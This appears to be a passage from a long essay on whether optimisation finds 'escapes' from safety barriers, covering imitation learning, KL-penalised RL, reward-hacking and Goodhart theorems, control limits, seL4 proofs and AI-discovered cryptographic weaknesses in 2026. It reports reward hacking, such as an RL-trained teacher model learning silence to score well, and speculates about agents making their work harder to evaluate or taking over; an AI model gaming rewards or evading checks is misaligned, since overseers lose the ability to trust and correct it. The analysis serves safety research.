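One reader of the argument objected that nobody has ever been able to take total control, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. Some would surely try. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because an imitator is unlikely to acquire that sort of power. Part of the case therefore depends on the imitator's limits, as in the first objection, rather than on its good behaviour.

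Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators would be dangerous, one of which they attribute to Yudkowsky. According to this argument, an imitator that can predict a person who is reasoning about how to reach a goal must contain a part that can reason about goals. That part might then discover that the best way to reach its own goal is to take control of people.

They have two replies. The first is that the imitator needs to reproduce human reasoning, which is decent but a bit lazy. It does not need the kind of reasoning that would lead it to take over a galaxy as a precaution. The second is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose part of the imitator works out which emails someone would have to send to get some computers built. The computers will not be built unless something sends the emails, and nobody has shown why that part of the imitator would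 be connected to the outside world in a way that lets it send them.

The second reply is weaker if developers connect the imitator to an email account. It will then send the emails it predicts a person would send, and if the person would have followed a plan, the imitator will follow it too. But the first reply still applies, because the plan would be one a person might have thought of.

Another of the six comes from David Krueger. "Do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". An imitator trained on people doing something very well might therefore adopt the simpler explanation of their behaviour. It would then do similar tasks as well as possible, which could include taking over the world to prevent interference.

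Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to explain all of its data. It would be odd to conclude that people plan perfectly in a few special situations when they act like ordinary humans nearly everywhere else. Human behaviour also never looks like perfect planning in this extreme sense. Someone who spends hours agonising over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is easy to distinguish from someone who first takes over the world to prevent interruptions, and an AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to make that distinction.

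This seems right for situations like those in the data, but it is less clear for new ones, where the data contain no examples of what a person would do.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They think long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible, are far more dangerous. But most of the systems people use fall in between. Developers first train a language model to predict mostly human-written text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its score on some objective.

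A discussion of the paper gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose an AI learns Pac-Man by copying players who are all very nice to the ghosts, so it will be nice to them too. If its developers then train it to get a high score, it will soon stop being nice, because being nice lowers its score.

The critic who gave this example thought that developers would have to add something like this. People keep learning for years after they meet a new problem, and the critic doubted that a pure imitator could copy this. As a test, the critic suggested showing a model how a chess program had improved from beginner to grandmaster, then asking the model to keep improving to a level far above any human, without further training. The critic was sure it would fail. The defender of imitation replied that better methods might imitate how people learn as well as what they do, and that a future imitator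 might pass the chess test if it could play as many practice games as the program had. Pure imitation might be enough if the defender is right; otherwise, developers will have to choose between a safer system and a more capable one.

A common compromise combines reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the method behind all the leading language models of the time and shows how it can fail.

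They study an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis might be that people behave decently. Another might be that they behave in exactly the same way until a particular event first happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Because the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit the past equally well, and the imitator can't rule out the second.

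The second hypothesis needs a longer program, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for good plans. If this takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. If Δ is 30, that is about a billionth. An imitator acting on its own would hardly ever behave this way, but a reinforcement learner can choose the behaviour every time, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats. This divergence is incurred only once, however long the learner then goes on maximising its reward.

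More data hardly helps. As the imitator gets more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes a longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

Both papers can be right. Krueger's imitator acts on the dangerous hypothesis because it gives that hypothesis the highest probability, and Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think it wouldn't. In the later stage of training, the hypothesis only has to be possible, because reinforcement learning can find behaviour to which the imitator gave a tiny probability. This stage replaces the pressure to be indistinguishable from a person with a limit on how far the system's behaviour can differ from a person's.

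Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher's reward for each student reply depended on how positive the reply sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers built the teacher so that its total KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

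With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 each. Silence earns more in total because silent exchanges are shorter. If an ordinary exchange took 32 tokens and a silent one took 8, for example, a conversation would have room for eight ordinary exchanges, worth at most 8 points, or thirty-two silent ones, worth 16. The teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges in. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher broke off the normal conversation. After a few silent turns, the original model also assigned a higher probability to silence, so continuing added very little.

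The teacher used almost all of its 10-nat allowance to move towards silence, and fell silent only some of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the conversations and chose the original teacher over the 10-nat one about 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat one about 89%.

An allowance of 10 nats lets a model do in every conversation what the original would do in about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was much further from human behaviour than from the model meant to stand in for human behaviour.

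The researchers acknowledge that a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. Their theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody could build, and the experiment didn't test their claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. But in the experiment, reinforcement learning did find a simple, inhuman way to score well while staying within a fairly tight KL limit. This shows that Cohen and Hutter's safety argument doesn't apply to a system just because it began as an imitator and its KL divergence from that starting point is small.

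The researchers suggest a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. For example, one hypothesis might be that a person would sign a contract 90% of the time and tear it up 10% of the time, and another that they would always sign. The cautious imitator then signs with probability 90% and never tears the contract up. With the remaining 10% probability, it asks a person what to do.

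As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a reinforcement learner with any finite KL limit can't do anything the person would never do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already shown that such an imitator asks for help less and less often, and that an event that would be unlikely with the person in charge has a limited probability with the imitator in charge.

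Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The researchers suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless they have a strong argument that the group covers all the possibilities that matter. They also expect the method to limit what superhuman systems can do, because some of the best ideas may be ones no person would have tried.

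## Does an escape always exist? Theorems about imperfect objectives

Whether a system searches for escapes matters only if an escape exists. Several researchers have tried to prove that one nearly always does. Most of their theorems are about proxies rather than barriers, but the two are closely related. A penalty in an AI's objective is a barrier, and if it has a gap, the objective is a proxy that scores whatever lies in the gap too highly.

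### Objectives that disagree about two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that later work has adopted. A policy's value under an objective, J, is the total reward it earns on average. Two objectives are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the objectives rank in opposite orders:

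J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Usually one objective is a proxy and the other is what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the points each room is worth, first to the owner and then under the proxy.

| Owner | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes. The proxy prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. |
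| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes. The proxy prefers a clean attic and bedroom to a clean kitchen. |

So a proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. With the proxy in the top row, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its score makes the owner worse off. Safe proxies are hard to tell from the others by looking at them, though. The last two rows have the same proxy, and whether it is hackable depends on whether the kitchen is worth more to the owner than the other two rooms together.

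### When almost every proxy is hackable

The robot in the table has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If it can also act at random, the proxy in the top row becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, earns on average 0.1 points a day from both the proxy and the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two objectives are hackable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the objectives rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Containing an open set roughly means that the set includes some policy together with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different.

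The proof describes each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these counts. If we imagine a map on which each point is a policy, each objective is an even slope with straight contour lines. Unless two slopes rise in exactly the same direction, some direction leads up one and down the other. In an open set of policies, there is always room for a short step that way, which reaches a policy that scores higher than the starting point on one objective and lower on the other.

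The theorem still applies if we rule out bad policies by keeping only those that score within some small margin of the best, or only those that hardly ever act at random, because each of these sets contains an open set.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that any objective has a second objective that, on almost any such set, ranks the policies differently without being hackable or trivial. We can find it by gradually changing the original objective's rewards into their opposites and stopping when two policies first tie. Policies must tie before they can swap places, so at that point the new objective has lost a distinction but not reversed one.

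*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small mistake in this result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every pair of policies ties at the same moment and the new objective is trivial. A set of only two policies, A and B, never meets this condition. If the owner prefers A to B, a proxy can only agree, disagree or be indifferent.

The result for finite sets is encouraging, but it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designers may have chosen another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more limited guarantee that, under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy. This covers the comparison designers may care about most, whether optimising the proxy has left them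 worse off than the reference policy would.

### Wrong models of the world

An agent with a perfect objective can still choose badly if it is wrong about what its actions will do. A delivery firm's software might have the right objective, early delivery, but predict that a motorway will be clear when it is usually jammed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models exploitable if one implies that policy A is better than policy B and the other implies the reverse.

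The paper proves a matching theorem for models. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one makes all the policies equally good. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because changing the model changes the visit counts. The new proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its probabilities. If two such functions slope in the same direction throughout a small region, they must rank all policies alike. The theorem about objectives follows as a special case.

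The guarantee for finite sets fails for models of the world, but the counterexample is less worrying than it sounds. In an everyday version of it, a stallholder sells either ice cream or umbrellas each day, and earns a point for selling ice cream in the sun or umbrellas in the rain. The first day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy. The stallholder can follow one of three policies, which are to always sell the right thing for the weather, always sell the wrong thing, or always sell ice cream.

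The policies rank in the same order whatever the weather does after that, with ice cream in the middle. No two models rank them differently, so no two models can do so without being exploitable. The guarantee therefore fails here, but a bad forecast can't mislead a stallholder who has only these three policies. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies have such a guarantee.

It also asks how far ahead an agent can safely plan if small mistakes don't matter. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point. Let δ be the most by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any event at the next step, and let ε be the tolerance in points. The model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than ε each, as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

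H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The horizon H here is an effective one, so an agent that discounts later rewards has a horizon of 11 if all its steps together count as much as 11 undiscounted steps. With a tolerance ε of one point and a model that is wrong by at most one percentage point (δ = 0.01), H is 11 steps. A model a hundred times as accurate extends it only to 101. A simpler but more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Under this rule, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

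Within the safe horizon, the guarantee covers every set of policies, so it holds for a planner of any strength. Under the exact theorem, almost every imperfect model is exploitable, but the guarantee is still possible because it doesn't count small disagreements.

### How much a reversal can cost

A reversal can be far too small to matter. Suppose the owner gives one point for each room cleaned, while the proxy gives 0.999 for the kitchen and 1 for each of the other two rooms. These objectives are hackable if the robot can act at random. It could clean the kitchen on one more day in a hundred and the attic on 0.9995 fewer. The owner would gain five millionths of a point a day, and the proxy would fall by the same amount. But the policy with the highest proxy score is to clean all three rooms every day, so an optimiser of unlimited power would do exactly what the owner wants.

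The theorems therefore don't establish that the best-scoring policy is bad, that a reversal makes the outcome much worse, or which policies a search will reach. The definition of hackability also counts reversals in which the policy with the lower proxy score is extremely good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the robot's objective hackable.

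They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but also write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but the cleaning robot is a counterexample to the inference that they therefore cannot be safely optimized. They do warn readers against drawing strong conclusions, and suggest that later work should weigh each reversal by how likely a search is to find it.

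There is also a simple result in the other direction. Suppose a proxy U never differs from the true value V by more than ε on any policy. Let p be the policy with the highest proxy score and b the policy with the highest true value. Then

V(p) ≥ U(p) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because p has the highest score. So choosing by the proxy loses at most 2ε, however strong the optimiser. For example, if kitchen scales are always accurate to within 5 grams, somebody who uses them to choose the heaviest potato will get one at most 10 grams lighter than the heaviest. That limit is the same for ten potatoes or ten billion. The loss can be the full 10 grams if the scales show 205 grams for both a 210-gram potato and a 200-gram one.

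This refutes any claim that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy must end badly. The proxy may be hackable in many places and still do its owner almost no harm. But the limit on the error has to hold for every policy, including policies that nobody has thought of. An engineer who understands how the scales work can guarantee such a limit for weighing potatoes. It is much harder to guarantee one for a learned model of what people value, and a bound with a large ε is useless even if it is true.

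### Errors that are small only on average

Developers usually measure a proxy's average error on a sample, and this average can be small even when the largest error is huge. Suppose there are a billion policies, each worth between 0 and 100 points, and the proxy is exactly right about all of them except one worthless policy, which it overrates by 1,000 points. Its average error is a millionth of a point.

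A tester who checks a million policies at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one, and would have to check half of all policies to have a 50% chance. An exact maximiser picks the bad policy every time, because that policy scores at least ten times as high as any other. A weaker optimiser that picks the best of a million random policies misses it 99.9% of the time, like the tester. Whether the error leads to disaster therefore depends on how the optimiser searches.

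Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a less extreme case with five possible outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is wrong by only about 0.05 on average, because its large errors are on rare outputs. A single output has an average true value of 0.31. Picking the best of eight by proxy score raises this to 0.68, mostly by finding c. With a hundred candidates the average falls to 0.29, and with a thousand to 0.10, because the winner is then almost always e.

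Wahi's other proxy is nearly right about every output except a, the most common one, which it scores at 0.90. Quality falls from the start, and picking the higher-scoring of just two outputs lowers it to 0.18. But half of all outputs have this error, so an ordinary test would reveal it. Rare errors are harder to notice, and they may lower quality only after selection has seemed to work well.

One remedy is to limit how far the system can move from the behaviour the developers tested. If the proxy's error varies by at most M points between outputs, Wahi shows that a policy with a KL divergence of d nats from the original can increase the average error by at most M√(d/2). With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an increase of at most 0.1 points. At 2 nats the limit is 1 point, which restricts nothing because the error can't vary by more than that anyway.

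The bound also gives only the worst case, so a policy that diverges further from the original isn't always more dangerous. In another of Wahi's examples, the original policy chooses equally among three worthless outputs, and the proxy overrates one of them by a point. A policy that chooses the overrated output 40% of the time has a larger error than the original at a divergence of only 0.013 nats, while a policy that mostly avoids it can have a smaller error at 0.28 nats.

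Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study a proxy that developers have compared with the true reward only on the behaviour of a reference policy. The two may correlate well there, but this places no limit on the error in situations that the reference policy never reaches. For a policy that stays within familiar situations, Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

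true improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

Here r is the correlation, G is the apparent improvement on the proxy, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation and action. Both improvements are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and G is 2. If D is 5, the policy is guaranteed to be better than the reference by at least 1. If D is 20, with the same G, the lower bound is −0.8, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

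### Heavy and light tails

For most proxies, which have neither a strict limit on their errors nor a single extreme error, the outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x as x grows, and a light tail otherwise. Errors that follow a bell curve have a light tail, while errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³ have a heavy one.

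Suppose an exam score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, and ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate might score 10 through luck alone or through a mixture of luck and ability.

| | Luck follows the same bell curve | Luck exceeds x with probability 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that luck exceeds 10 | 8 × 10^−24 | 1 × 10^−3 |
| Chance that ability and luck both exceed 5 | 8 × 10^−14 | 2 × 10^−9 |

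With bell-curve luck, the mixture is about ten billion times as likely as luck alone, because two fairly unusual things are much more likely than one extremely unusual one. Candidates who score 10 then have an average ability of 5. With heavy-tailed luck, luck alone is over 400,000 times as likely as the mixture, so a candidate who scores 10 probably has ordinary ability and got hold of the answers.

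In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. They treat the proxy as the true value plus an independent error, and keep only options that score above a threshold. If the error is light-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, moderate selection still raises the average, but as the threshold keeps rising, the average falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

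A KL penalty can also fail when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. If the error is distributed like the heavy-tailed luck in the table, outputs overrated by more than a million points have a probability of 10^−18. Raising that probability to one in a million adds at least a point to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. If the error followed a bell curve, the same change would require about 500,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve any average score, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy.

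Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models of the time, which score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails probably didn't explain the failures that other researchers had seen with such models. They suspect instead that the assumption of independence was wrong.

Their counterexample shows how much that assumption matters. Let the true value follow the standard bell curve. Options worth between −1 and 1 have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy is exactly right about all the others. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. But a score of 20 is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from a brilliant option with none. However high the bar, the average true value of the survivors never rises above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because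 a high bar favours options at the top of the mediocre range.)

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI, because strong selection can produce worse results than no selection. It relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, about particular families of distributions. In some of these, the true value falls without bound as selection gets stronger.

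The argument assumes that, for real AI systems, the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* defends this as plausible, because people care about many things that the proxy leaves out, and the error can grow along any of them. It also points out that nobody can measure the error's tail without a formula for what people want, so nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm. This is a good reason for caution when the stakes are high. But it also means that nobody can show the tail is heavy, so the conclusion that harm is the default is a judgement rather than a theorem.

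### Effort that nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that reward hacking is close to inevitable, without assuming anything about tails. They adapt a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

In the model, work has N kinds of quality, and the evaluation rewards only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns to each. It gives weight λ to its measured reward and weight 1 − λ to the true value of its work. Wang and Huang prove that if λ is above zero and K is less than N, the agent puts too little effort into the kinds of quality the evaluation leaves out, so the work is worth less than it could be.

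Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between making its program correct, which the evaluation rewards, and making it readable, which it doesn't. The developers value both equally, and each improves with the square root of the time spent on it. Ideally the agent would spend five hours on each. If λ is 0.5, it spends eight hours on correctness and two on readability, and the total value is about 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.1, it spends about 5.5 hours on correctness and 4.5 on readability, and the loss is about 0.14%.

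So the theorem establishes a distortion, which may be very small. Wang and Huang call it reward hacking, but it could be as minor as a slightly less readable program, which is very different from an escape.

The result also depends, more than it may appear to, on the assumption that some kinds of quality earn no reward. Wang and Huang say that any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work satisfies this assumption, and that a single overall score is the extreme case because it compresses everything into one number. But a single score can give the right weight to every kind of quality, as a good examiner's mark might, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. Wahi makes the same point about scores in general. The distortion comes from what the score leaves out or weights wrongly, not from how many numbers it contains.

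Another theorem in the paper is about agents that use tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs can each go wrong in a new way, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, evaluators will cover a shrinking fraction of what needs checking. For example, if they can check all 45 pairs at first, and the budget and the number of tools both grow tenfold, they can check only 450 of the 4,950 pairs, or about 9%. This is a plausible warning about complicated systems, but the harm depends on how much the unchecked pairs matter, which the theorem does not establish.

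Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. That would be much closer to an escape than neglecting readability is. Their argument for this is only partial and needs assumptions they consider less secure than the rest.

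## Barriers that no amount of search removes

The theorems about imperfect objectives mostly show where escapes must exist. Other results show that a particular barrier has no escape of a certain kind, or that the only one would require more resources than any optimiser could have. Each of these results rules out only some escapes, so it matters which ones.

### The energy needed to try every key

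AES-256, a widely used cipher, has a 256-bit key, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Somebody with no cleverer method has to go through them in turn, and even counting that far takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, that is about 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. (A refrigerator could make the computer colder, but running it would cost at least as much energy as it saved.)

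If each step of the count erases one bit, the whole count takes about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the count would take its entire output for nearly 3 × 10^20 years. The Sun will last only about ten billion years in all, so the count would need the lifetime output of nearly thirty billion Suns, which makes an escape like this feasible only in the loosest sense.

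The same calculation for a 128-bit key gives about 10^16 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in under four months. Landauer's limit therefore does not rule out trying every 128-bit key, but the energy use of present-day hardware does. An efficient Bitcoin-mining chip uses roughly 10^−11 joules per guess, so trying every key would take several million times as much energy as humanity uses in a year.

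Even for 256-bit keys, the limit does not rule out every approach. It applies to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never erases any, could in principle avoid it. Hans-Joachim Bremermann's separate limit on the speed of computing would still apply, but it is very loose. A computer with the mass of the Earth running at that limit, which nobody has any idea how to build, could count to 2^256 in under three minutes.

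A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could find a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. For a 256-bit key, that is about 2^128 steps, still far too many for any machine engineers know how to build.

An attacker may also find a flaw in the cipher that makes most of the search unnecessary. Triple DES, an older cipher, has a 168-bit key, but a known attack takes only about 2^112 steps, though it also needs an enormous amount of memory. At Landauer's limit, the attack reduces the energy needed from 28 seconds of the Sun's output to roughly the amount fifteen British homes use in a year. An attacker who bribes somebody for the key needs to try only that key. The energy calculation is therefore a very good argument, but only against exhaustive search.

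### What a controller cannot see

Some barriers would hold against an attacker with unlimited energy. A one-time pad encrypts a message by shifting each letter by a different random amount. If the encrypted message has five letters, there are about 12 million possible keys, and a computer can try them all in a moment. But the results include every possible five-letter text, including HOUSE and TRAIN, and nothing in the encrypted message favours one over another, so the attacker learns nothing more about the message by searching.

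This depends on the key being random, secret and used only once. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union issued duplicate pages of some of its pads, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of the messages.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a more general limit on what a controller can do without information. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, which is n bits if the system is equally likely to be in any of 2^n states. A controller that narrows down the system's state reduces its entropy. If ΔH is that reduction, then

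ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the controller has about the system's starting state.

Their simplest example amounts to a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, with a button that switches it between the two. A controller that can't see the lamp can press the button or leave it alone, but either way the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off. More intelligence would not help the blind controller, but a button that always turned the lamp off would.

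*Proof Explained* considers each action separately. In all the cases where the controller chooses a particular action after looking, it does what a blind controller committed to that action would do, but from a narrower range of starting states. It therefore can't reduce the remaining entropy by more than ΔH_blind. Its only other advantage is the narrowing itself, which reduces entropy by I(X; C) bits on average.

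The limit is especially strict for chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. Suppose the uncertainty about an object's position doubles at every step, whatever the controller does. The controller then needs at least one new bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty growing. To keep the object within a particular centimetre, the controller must locate it to within half a centimetre at each step. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

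A small secret can give a controller a large amount of control. Suppose a million switches are each equally likely to be up or down, and a console puts them all down if someone enters a random 50-bit password. A controller with the password can remove a million bits of uncertainty. Without the password, it gets a single guess, and so removes about a billionth of a bit on average.

The theorem still holds because, as *Proof Explained* emphasises, ΔH_blind is the best blind result over all possible starting conditions. Those include the case in which the password happens to be the one that the blind controller always enters, so ΔH_blind is already about a million bits. The theorem is therefore of little use to the console's owner. The password protects the switches because it is hard to guess, and a leak would remove that protection all at once.

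Some barriers work because the optimiser lacks information that search can't supply. If the tax office chose a tenth of firms for audit by a fair lottery, drawn after they had filed their accounts, the haulage company's accountants could not reduce its 10% chance of an audit by predicting the draw. They could still bribe whoever runs the lottery, or file accounts that would survive an audit.

### What a proof excludes

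A mathematical proof can rule out an escape even for an optimiser with plenty of energy and information. The best-known example in software is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. Later proofs showed that the specification stops programs from reading or changing data without permission, and extended the result to the compiled kernel for some processors.

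The proof for the seL4 kernel shows that no program running on it can access data that it shouldn't. The proof covers every possible input, so a cleverer attacker gains nothing by searching through them. Testing could never have established this, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. If a program does access such data, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false.

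| What the proofs assume or leave out | How an escape could still happen |
|---|---|
| The processor enforces the memory permissions that the kernel sets. | Meltdown, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2018, let programs on many processors read memory that was off limits. |
| Memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. | In some memory chips, reading one row very often can change bits in the next row. |
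| The start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions are correct. | A mistake there could leave the kernel in a state that the proof never considers. |
| Devices can't write to protected memory. | A faulty network card might overwrite part of the kernel. |
| The owner has given each program the right permissions. | An administrator might give a game access to the payroll files. |
| The proofs of confidentiality don't cover timing. | A program might work out a secret from how long another program takes to run. |

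The last row describes the same sort of leak as the one in Arbital's password program.

The proof still has value despite these gaps. An attacker who could once have looked for a fault in any of thousands of lines of code now has to find one in the hardware, the configuration or something else on a fairly short list, which engineers can also check. But the list depends on how well people understand the machine, and few engineers before 2018 would have thought to include Meltdown.

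Proving that a powerful AI system will do no harm would be much harder than proving the seL4 kernel correct. A kernel's designers can specify exactly which memory each program may read, but nobody has an exact specification of harm. The world is also so complex that any model of it would leave out a great deal.

### Cryptography in late 2026

Most of the cryptography on the internet has no proof of this kind. Cryptographers often prove that breaking a system would mean solving some mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. They believe it is hard because experts have failed to solve it for years, sometimes decades. In 2026 AI systems began to test that belief.

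In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found two new cryptographic attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. That work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other was on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten.

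The findings that followed did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies had confirmed three days earlier that the weaknesses affected some current systems, but had seen no "immediate and widespread threat".

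The companies did not name the algorithms. In guidance published on 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, but did not list RSA, another common system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, which is a well-informed but unofficial reading.

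If the new attack works, the Landauer calculation for 256-bit keys would not have ruled it out. An elliptic-curve key has a mathematical structure that an AES key lacks, and the best attack known before 2026 already needed only about 2^128 steps to break a 256-bit curve. The new attack presumably needs fewer.

The joint statement adds that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". While people relied on these systems, many capable people looked for such escapes and announced none. Anyone who concluded that there were none to find was wrong. This is probably the clearest recent evidence for the argument from optimisation pressure, because a stronger search got through a barrier that had not changed.

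Other barriers held, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are very large. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards.

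An attack can be fast in theory and hopeless in practice because theorists describe how the number of steps grows and leave out constants. For a fixed number of components, the new attack takes a number of steps that grows like n^(c log₂ n), where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. The standards use n = 256. If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, which a large computer could manage. If c were 16, it would take 2^1024. The real formula is more complicated, but constants matter in the same way. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack's advantage appears only when n is far larger than in any of the standards. Stronger versions of the standards add components but keep n the same, so choosing one doesn't bring n closer to the sizes at which the attack does well.

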